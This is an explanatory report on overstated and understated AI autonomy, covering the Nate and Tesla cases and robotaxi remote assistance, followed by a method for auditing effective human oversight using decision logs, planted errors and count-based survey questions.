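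In February 2020 a potential investor asked Saniger about the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". A survey question about autonomy could hardly be better. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Saniger replied that the app succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and over 99% on the sites its customers used most. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders by hand. In June 2021 an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

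Saniger's reply covered "the automation piece only" and assumed a set of users who represented the whole world. The investor had asked about "today", although a defence lawyer might argue that these conditions made the reply an estimate of how the technology would perform.

The investor also tried the app, and the purchase went through, but this was weak evidence of automation because an order placed by a worker in the Philippines arrives just like one placed by software. The SEC alleges that Nate kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of potential investors whose later orders they should complete promptly.

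Most employees couldn't have corrected the figure. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and called the data a trade secret. An employee answering a survey could therefore have repeated the company's claim in good faith, even though the dashboard showed the true rate.

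Saniger raised over $42 million for Nate. A report in The Information raised doubts about the company in June 2022. Nate then failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023, and investors lost nearly all of their investment. An automation rate of zero doesn't describe the company's whole history, because by late 2021 the app completed many orders without manual work, using simple bots that Saniger had earlier told investors it didn't need.

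Prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025, and the SEC sued at the same time. *The First Real Test* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, calls this the first AI disclosure case to head for trial instead of a settlement. As of June 2026, both cases were at an early stage, and a conference in the criminal case was scheduled for that November.

### Hidden workers and nominal reviewers

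Nate allegedly attributed its contractors' work to software, whereas an employer whose hiring manager clicks through red applicants attributes software's decisions to a person. In both cases the declared division of work is wrong, and an outsider sees only the finished order or rejection.

The two errors can also hide each other in an average. Suppose a survey covers a shopping app that claims 95% automation but has people do everything, and the lender from earlier, whose clerk signs every recommendation but would catch errors in only 20% of them:

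| Firm | Declared autonomy | Effective autonomy | Error in the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app | 95% | 0% | 95 points too high |
| Lender | 0% | 80% | 80 points too low |
| Average | 47.5% | 40% | 7.5 points too high |

The average of the two answers looks fairly accurate, although both are badly wrong. A survey that covers both start-ups and banks could therefore produce a plausible total even if none of its answers are reliable.

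The consequences differ, though. The app's customers get a person's attention, which may well be better than the software's, but its investors paid for a business that could grow cheaply and got one whose wage bill rises with every order. The lender's customers lose a check they may have been counting on.

Hidden workers are also much easier to find than clerks who sign files without reading them. Hidden workers need wages, contracts, training and computers, and their colleagues write messages about them. A clerk's signature looks the same whether or not the clerk has read the file.

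### Tesla's labels

Presto and Nate each gave investors a misleading number, while Tesla has described its driver assistance differently to different audiences. From May 2021, it marketed the system to buyers under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described it as designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

Tesla described the technology more cautiously to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had accused it of false advertising. Its lawyers argued that it had repeatedly told drivers to supervise the car, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). They also said that "capability" referred to what the cars could do after future updates. ArenaEV's *Tesla rebrands FSD in China to Tesla Assisted Driving* gives the system's official class as level 2, which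 on SAE's scale leaves the driver responsible at all times.

In December 2025, the California DMV adopted a judge's conclusion that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were misleading, because the cars couldn't drive themselves when Tesla published the advertisements and still couldn't (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days, but the department gave the company 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot". Tesla dropped the word from its Californian marketing and kept both licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

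Tesla has asked a Los Angeles court to overturn the decision (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (KFI AM 640, 2026) quotes Tesla's argument that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that they didn't make the car autonomous. Tesla also complains that the department called no consumers as witnesses, which is a fair objection to any claim about how many buyers the names misled. But Tesla's argument about the repeated statements also means that it gave buyers a name that suggested more autonomy than the statements described.

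The most recent ruling in California came in a separate lawsuit by buyers over Tesla's statement that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court decided that thousands of them couldn't sue as a group because they couldn't show that they had all seen the statement. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the judges did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case continues.

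That same month, Tesla began selling the system in parts of Europe as "Assisted Driving" (Moon, *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe*, 2026). Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) explains that Tesla changed the name to help the system win approval. According to 24matins' *Tesla* (2026), Germany had got Tesla to change the name and promised in return to support quick approval across Europe. In China the name is "Tesla Assisted Driving".

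S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reports that an update renamed "Autopilot" as "Self-Driving" in the cars' on-screen menus. The DMV had objected to "Autopilot" in marketing, but the new name arguably promises more autonomy.

### Remote help for robotaxis

Robotaxis are a harder case because they do drive with nobody at the wheel, but their software can request help from a remote worker in unclear situations. Companies describe this help in ways that are difficult to compare.

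In November 2023 the New York Times reported that workers assisted the cars of Cruise, then owned by General Motors, every 2.5 to five miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, responded that the cars received remote help for 2% to 4% of their driving time. He added that the cars often requested help before it was clear they needed it, and solved many of the problems before a worker looked.

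Both figures can be true. At an average of 10 miles an hour, a car that requests help every four miles does so every 24 minutes. If it gets help 3% of the time, each request takes about 43 seconds. Cruise could have called its cars 97% autonomous even though they requested help an average of once per four-mile trip.

Waymo, a competitor, has emphasised who controls the car rather than how often staff help. In 2024 it explained that its remote staff respond to the car's requests for help and suggest what to do, while the software keeps driving and can reject the advice. This is importantly different from steering the car remotely. But if a car stops at a blocked junction and waits for an answer, the worker takes part in that decision even though the software is driving. Outsiders can't judge how much an operator's cars depend on people unless it publishes how often they request help, how often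 they wait for it and how often they follow wrong advice.

Remote help is not in itself evidence of deception. Presto misled investors because it claimed to have eliminated human order taking. A robotaxi company that explains its use of remote staff hasn't made an equivalent claim.

### Does the audience decide the direction?

These cases fit the idea that firms overstate autonomy to investors and customers and understate it to regulators. Tesla is the most useful case because comparing one company's statements about one family of products avoids many of the differences that would arise in comparing, say, a start-up with a bank.

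But the audience alone doesn't explain how companies describe autonomy, since Tesla described the system to its own investors in modest terms. Burnett, in *Tesla drops autonomy from FSD branding*, reports that Elon Musk's pay package calls it an "advanced driving system" and indicates that a person must monitor it. A possible reason, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026), is that Musk's pay depends partly on reaching 10 million active subscriptions to the system. A modest definition makes that target easier to meet because subscriptions count even if the cars can't drive themselves.

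Presto's case also fits poorly with the idea that a firm's answer depends on its audience. Presto made its false claims in documents filed with a regulator, which investors also read. After it learned of the investigation, it told the truth to the same readers in the same kind of document, because the risk of getting caught had risen. A better version of the idea is that a firm's answer leans towards whatever benefits the firm, until the expected penalty outweighs the gain. Knowing the audience helps to predict which way the answer will lean, mostly because it indicates what the firm stands to gain.

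Some companies report wrong figures without intending to deceive. The SEC needed to show only that Presto was negligent, and nobody at Presto was formally responsible for checking that its filings were accurate. A founder may also sincerely expect the technology to improve enough to match the sales pitch. At the restaurants testing Presto's newer version, the share of orders that needed no off-site worker did rise from zero to about 30%.

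### How common is exaggeration?

Presto and Nate aren't isolated cases. Quinn Emanuel lists two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $225,000 and $175,000 in 2024 to settle charges that they had advertised AI abilities they didn't have. The SEC accused a Las Vegas firm of raising $4.7 million for trading bots that didn't exist (Bloomberg Law, *Vegas Firm's Options Trading Bots Didn't Really Exist, SEC Says*, 2025). A California jury found that the founder of Block Bits had deceived investors by saying its automatic trading platform was running (Law360, *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*). Most of these firms lacked the technology altogether, so their cases provide little evidence about companies that have a working product and exaggerate its autonomy.

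A list of known cases can't show how common exaggeration is unless we also know what share of exaggerators get caught. Suppose regulators have caught ten of the 10,000 companies that sell AI exaggerating. If they catch half of all exaggerators, there are 20, or 0.2% of the companies. If they catch one in a hundred, there are 1,000, or 10%.

The cases that reach court are also unusual. Nate collapsed and its investors lost their money, which gave them a strong reason to help the authorities. If its AI had started working in 2021, the same statements might never have attracted attention. The SEC is unlikely to pursue a company for telling investors that its software is less independent than it is, so more of its cases would involve overclaiming than underclaiming even if both were equally common.

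Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a Delaware ruling that a company can be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by presenting AI as a working product when it isn't. Firms that fear such a case will probably choose their words more carefully, but "Supervised" in brackets is easy to add, and investors would learn less from it than from the figure on Nate's dashboard.

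## How to measure effective autonomy without relying on self-report

Nate's dashboard allegedly showed what share of orders its software completed without people. A lender could build a similar dashboard from its own records, but it would show how often clerks accept the AI's recommendations, not how they would respond to a wrong one. To measure effective autonomy, an auditor or regulator needs both the records and a test with planted errors.

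### The formula

Let *a* be the share of decisions that nobody reviews, and let *c* be the catch rate for the rest. Then:

effective autonomy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *c*)

The formula counts every unreviewed decision, because any error in one takes effect. It then adds the reviewed decisions multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss.

Suppose a lender correctly reports that nobody reviews 2% of its loan decisions. Its effective autonomy still depends almost entirely on its clerks:

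| Catch rate | Calculation | Effective autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% + 98% × 10% | about 12% |
| 50% | 2% + 98% × 50% | 51% |
| 13.6% | 2% + 98% × 86.4% | about 87% |

The lender would give the same survey answer in all three cases. Its 2% is only a minimum, because effective autonomy could range from 2% if clerks catch every error to 100% if they catch none. The 2% figures in the UK surveys aren't even a minimum, because they don't count decisions.

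The 13.6% figure comes from Anthropic's test of people supervising a programming agent, so it isn't a reliable estimate for lending. Loan clerks read payslips instead of computer commands, and have different training and reasons to be careful. A lender has to test its own clerks to learn their catch rate.

An auditor must also avoid counting the same lapse twice. The earlier clerk would catch every error in 20 files and accept the other 80 unread. The auditor can treat the unread files as unreviewed (*a* = 80%, *c* = 100%) or as badly reviewed (*a* = 0%, *c* = 20%), and effective autonomy is 80% either way. Combining *a* = 80% with *c* = 20% would wrongly give 96%. The simplest rule is to count a decision as reviewed if it needed a person's approval, and let the catch rate reflect how careless that approval was.

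### Choosing the decision to count

The auditor has to define the decision before counting anything. "Offering or refusing a loan" is a usable definition, while "the lending system" isn't, because it covers several kinds of decision.

The count should include applications that never reach a clerk. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, treats oversight as depending partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not just on who the reviewers are. Suppose the lender's AI makes 10,000 recommendations a month and 200 take effect without review (the 2% above). If the software also automatically closes 1,000 applications because it classifies their documents as unreliable, the unreviewed share is 1,200 out of 11,000, or about 11%.

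### What the log needs to contain

For each decision, the auditor needs six pieces of information:

| Log field | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| AI output, with the system's version | To know what would have happened without the clerk |
| Final outcome | To see whether the clerk's change took effect |
| Reviewer (a code is enough) | To separate reviewed from unreviewed decisions and compare workloads |
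| Time open | To find approvals too fast for anyone to have read the file |
| Evidence viewed | To see whether the clerk looked beyond the AI's summary |
| Later reversal, with its date and reason | To find real errors that the clerk missed |

Published checklists cover some of this. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in firms' compliance with the EU's AI Act, checks for the system's identity, the time, the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags. A security standard that *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes calls for the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. Neither list includes the evidence the reviewer viewed, although that is often the best clue to whether a review took place.

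*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs leave out how people exercised their oversight. It proposes recording the AI's declared role, its observed role, and who finally owned the decision. This log would show the gap between nominal and effective autonomy in each case.

The final outcome matters because a reviewer may spot an error but lack the power to correct it. If a supervisor routinely reinstates the recommendations that a clerk rejects, the clerk's overrides rarely change the outcome. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of control, and recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers could change outcomes.

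Override rates can also include changes that don't affect the decision. A clerk who fixes the spelling in refusal letters could have a high override rate without ever reversing a refusal. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for such records, includes a flag that shows whether a change edited the decision or replaced it with a different one.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests tracking later reversals by recording what kind of review each output had, whether AI helped with the review, how serious any defect was and how long it took to find. The proposal concerns research at AI companies, but a lender could record the same things about its loans. Even a good log misses phone calls and conversations between colleagues, so the auditor should also watch a few reviewers at work.

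### Sampling files and planting errors

A single random sample of all decisions may contain very few of the ones that matter most, so the auditor should draw separate random samples of approvals, rejections and unusually large loans. An experienced second reviewer then decides each case without seeing the original result. This gives an estimate of how often the AI is wrong and examples of its mistakes.

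Small samples can mislead when errors are rare. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) used random audits of past data to decide how much fraud screening could be left to software. On one dataset, that share averaged 67.4%, but the middle 95% of results ran from 32.6% to 95.5%, depending on which events the audit included. On another, the average was 84.4% and the range was only 80.6% to 87.9%. A firm that reported only the average would hide this difference.

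The auditor next plants errors that resemble the real ones, mixes them with correct outputs and sends them through the clerks' normal queue.

The measured catch rate depends on which errors are planted. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A lender that planted wrong incomes but never removed a payslip might therefore overestimate its clerks' catch rate. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms, and doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. The lender can measure false alarms by including correct files, and can make its planted errors more realistic by copying mistakes that its second reviewer found.

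*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI models build and test, recommends also testing reviewers without the AI's help. The comparison helps explain a low catch rate. If clerks catch 80% of errors unaided but 30% when they can see the AI's recommendation, they are probably relying on it too much. If they catch 30% either way, they need training or better information.

### How many errors to plant

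For a 95% margin of error of ten percentage points, the number of planted errors is:

*n* = 1.96² × *c* × (1 − *c*) ÷ 0.1²

The number of errors needed is largest, at 97, when the catch rate is 50%. If the catch rate were 90%, about 35 would be enough, but the auditor doesn't know the rate beforehand, so 100 is a sensible number to plan for. A margin of five points would require 385 errors.

The calculation treats every planted error as an independent test. If the auditor picks ten clerks from a large team and gives each ten errors, some clerks will catch most of theirs and others will miss most, so the results will estimate the whole team's catch rate less precisely than 100 independent tests would. With a modest correlation of 0.1 among the same clerk's results, the auditor would need about 185 errors at ten per clerk.

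### Separate results for approvals and rejections

A lender's clerks may check approvals carefully, because a bad loan costs money, but barely look at rejections. Suppose the AI recommends approving 8,000 of the month's 10,000 applicants and rejecting the other 2,000. The 200 smallest loans go through without review. The auditor plants 100 wrong approvals and 100 wrong rejections, and the clerks catch 60 of the wrong approvals and 10 of the wrong rejections.

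| AI's recommendation | Decisions | Not reviewed | Catch rate | Effective autonomy | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 8,000 | 2.5% | 60% | 41.5% | 32% to 51% |
| Reject | 2,000 | 0% | 10% | 90% | 84% to 96% |
| All | 10,000 | 2% | 50% | 51% | 44% to 59% |

A human signed every rejection, but nine in ten mistaken rejections would stand. A wrongly rejected applicant who relied on the overall 51% would therefore trust the clerks far too much.

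The bottom row weights each catch rate by the number of reviewed decisions. If the auditor pooled the planted errors instead, the catch rate would be 70 out of 200, or 35%, and effective autonomy would be 66%. That autonomy figure is too high because rejections made up half the planted errors but only a fifth of the reviewed decisions.

Effective autonomy also weights every decision equally, although the AI may make more mistakes in one group. Suppose it is wrong in 1% of approvals and 10% of rejections, which makes 80 wrong approvals and 200 wrong rejections a month. About 33 of the wrong approvals and 180 of the wrong rejections would take effect, or 76% of all errors. The auditor should also report this percentage if the second review gives a usable estimate of the error rates.

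Dividing the decisions further, for example by loan size, would require about 100 more planted errors for each new group and could take months. Planting all 100 among one month's 2,000 rejections would put one in about every 21 files, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Spreading them over five months lowers the rate to about 1%.

### Reporting the result

The closest published proposal to this kind of audit is *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft involving the non-profit MLCommons. It proposes a standard profile for every agent that a financial firm uses, with three levels of evidence. At the lowest level, the firm compiles the profile from its own documents and settings. At the second, the firm also runs its own tests on the agent, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs the tests.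 Most survey answers about autonomy would reach only the lowest level.

Hsu and colleagues would also judge autonomy by behaviour. An agent belongs in the tier where a person approves every material action only if the approval logs show reviewers taking time, sometimes editing proposals and sometimes rejecting them. If reviewers accept proposals reflexively, the agent moves up a tier, regardless of its settings. This rule could misclassify a very accurate agent, because even a careful reviewer would find little to edit or reject. Hsu and colleagues also include tests in which the firm intercepts harmless wrong proposals, and those results should count for more than rejection rates.

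An audit of a lender's clerks should also lapse after changes such as a new model or wider permissions, as the proposed profiles do. The audit report should therefore give the period, the software version, the kinds of error planted and who chose them, next to a figure such as "51%, range 44% to 59%".

### Survey questions that ask for counts

Regulators can't audit every firm, but they could rewrite their questionnaires so that firms have to consult their records:

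| Usual question | Replacement |
|---|---|
| How autonomous is your AI? | Last month, how many loan decisions took effect, and how many of those did not need a person's approval? |
| Does a human review its outputs? | Of the outputs that needed approval, how many did reviewers reject or change, and how many did they approve without opening the file? |
| Is your human oversight effective? | In the past year, how many planted errors did you put to reviewers, and how many did they reject or change? |

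Counting the decisions that needed no approval gives *a*. The imaginary lender with three AI systems would report 38,000 out of 40,000, or 95%, which none of the four surveys could detect.

Counting the files that clerks approve without opening is useful even if a firm has never tested its clerks with planted errors. If 2% of decisions need no approval and clerks approve 70% of the rest unread, effective autonomy is at least 2% + 98% × 70%, or about 71%, unless clerks can spot some errors from the summary screen. If the log exists, an analyst could probably extract both counts in an afternoon.

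Each question should offer "We have no record" as an answer, so that firms don't guess or enter zero. Many would have to choose it, because only about half of the firms in the 2026 UK survey carried out ongoing monitoring. The answers would still be self-reported, but a regulator could ask for the log behind any number that looked odd, which it can't do for a label like "decision support".

### What the EU AI Act requires

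The EU's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The sensitive uses include employment and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

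Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a lender starts using a credit model before December 2027, the duties apply only once the model's design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without a significant design change.

Three articles matter most for measuring autonomy:

- **Logs (Article 12).** High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets out, the rule to log who verified a result covers only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It doesn't extend to lenders or employers.
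- **Human oversight (Article 14).** People must be able to oversee the system effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the design must enable them to do, including understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding its output and stopping it.
- **Duties of firms that use the system (Article 26).** They must give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that they must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, although banks keep theirs under financial services law.

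None of these articles requires anyone to measure a catch rate. A lender could give its clerks a warning about automation bias and a working "reject" button without finding out whether they use the button. Six months of storage is also short for lending, because a borrower may default years after a clerk approves the loan. Other laws may require longer storage, or limit it to protect personal data.

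*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record may satisfy the letter of the logging duty without showing that effective oversight was possible. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisation chart as evidence of oversight. It wants them to specify who the reviewer is, what authority that person has, what triggers an intervention and how problems are escalated. A planted-error test would show whether the named reviewer notices mistakes, which none of those documents can show.

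The same 2026 regulation lets officials from the Commission's AI Office check what firms tell it by entering premises, examining records and questioning staff. Firms can face fines for misleading answers. But these powers mainly cover AI systems built by the company that made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Other supervisors oversee many of the systems that banks provide.

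### Gaming, staff privacy and cost

Firms could respond to audits by setting override quotas. A clerk who has to change 5% of recommendations may pick them at random, but a test with both wrong and correct files exposes this. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* also recommends examining the reasons for rejections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* would require reasons for agreements too, and an audit of some of those agreements.

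A firm could also game the planted errors by choosing obvious ones or warning its clerks. The regulator or an independent assessor should choose them, keep them secret and replace them regularly. Clerks may still learn to recognise the planted errors, so the auditor should check whether they also catch the real errors that the second reviewer finds.

Staff may reasonably object to software that records how long they spend on every file. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a firm whose logs identified the customer's organisation but not the individual reviewer. Recording the reviewer's identity would have required rebuilding part of the system and might have conflicted with data privacy.

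The audit doesn't need anyone's name, because it measures the team. Ten errors per clerk are far too few to judge a person, because a clerk with a true catch rate of 60% could easily catch four or eight by luck. A firm could use codes instead of names, publish only team results and agree with staff not to use the results for discipline. It could also drop the timing data, because the catch rate doesn't depend on it. These promises depend on the firm's willingness to keep them, so they should be in writing before the test begins.

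The time required is a stronger objection for small firms. If each planted error takes 15 minutes to prepare and five to review, 100 errors take about 33 hours. A lender that makes 300 decisions a month could instead plant 25 over a year, in about eight hours. The margin of error would be up to 20 percentage points, which is still small enough to distinguish a catch rate of 14% from one of 90%. A trade body could save more time by supplying test files to all its members. Hsu and colleagues similarly reserve independent testing for higher-risk agents.

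### Harm to applicants and confidential results

If a clerk misses an error planted in a real applicant's file, that person could be wrongly denied a loan. The auditor should use invented applicants, or have the software block the decision before it takes effect. Invented files must also stay out of credit records and interview shortlists. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when, and should see the correct answers afterwards.

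Even a harmless test takes time, which matters more in some jobs. A police officer assessing an invented case of domestic violence might keep a real victim waiting. In such work it would be better to replay old cases during training. Officers would know they were being tested and would probably try harder, so their catch rate in training is best read as a maximum.

Firms will also worry about confidentiality, sometimes with good reason. A lender that announces that its clerks miss 90% of forged payslips encourages forgery. It can instead give the details to its regulator and publish only the overall figure. Hsu and colleagues suggest letting the assessor work on site and using a cryptographic commitment (a kind of digital fingerprint) to prove that confidential test inputs haven't changed. Customers and researchers would then have to trust the regulator's reading of the details, but that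 is better than trusting the firm's own description.

### Oversight without case-by-case review

Some firms choose not to review individual decisions and instead control the system in other ways. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox that isolates an agent's tools so they can't do anything dangerous. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium suggested preset circuit breakers for some high-risk uses.

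Staff can also watch for patterns across cases instead of judging each one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI that evaluates job applicants from transcribed interviews, where the transcription may work less well for some people. Some staff can disregard the AI's evaluation of an individual applicant, and others can stop the software altogether.

The formula for effective autonomy does not account for safeguards that limit losses or make them reversible. An agent that refunds up to £50 without approval has an effective autonomy of 100%, and so does one that moves millions. Both figures are correct, because no person would stop either agent's mistakes, but they are a poor guide to danger. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent that acts alone but has a tested way to fail safely may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable human. An auditor should therefore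 report the largest possible loss from one decision, and how quickly the firm can reverse it, alongside the effective autonomy.

Spot checks also need a separate measure, because they are better at revealing recurring faults than at correcting individual mistakes. If staff check a random 10% of refunds and recognise 80% of the errors they see, they will find only 8% of all errors. But if a fault affects one refund in 20, checking 100 refunds gives them about a 98% chance of finding at least one example, and the firm can then repair the agent.

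Spot checks can cover very little of what agents do. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity at leading AI developers, and automatic monitors handle most of the rest. At that level *a* is practically 100%, and more attentive reviewers would hardly change the result. The auditor would learn more by planting harmless faults before the monitors see the work, then counting how many the monitors flag, how many of those reach a person and how many that person stops.
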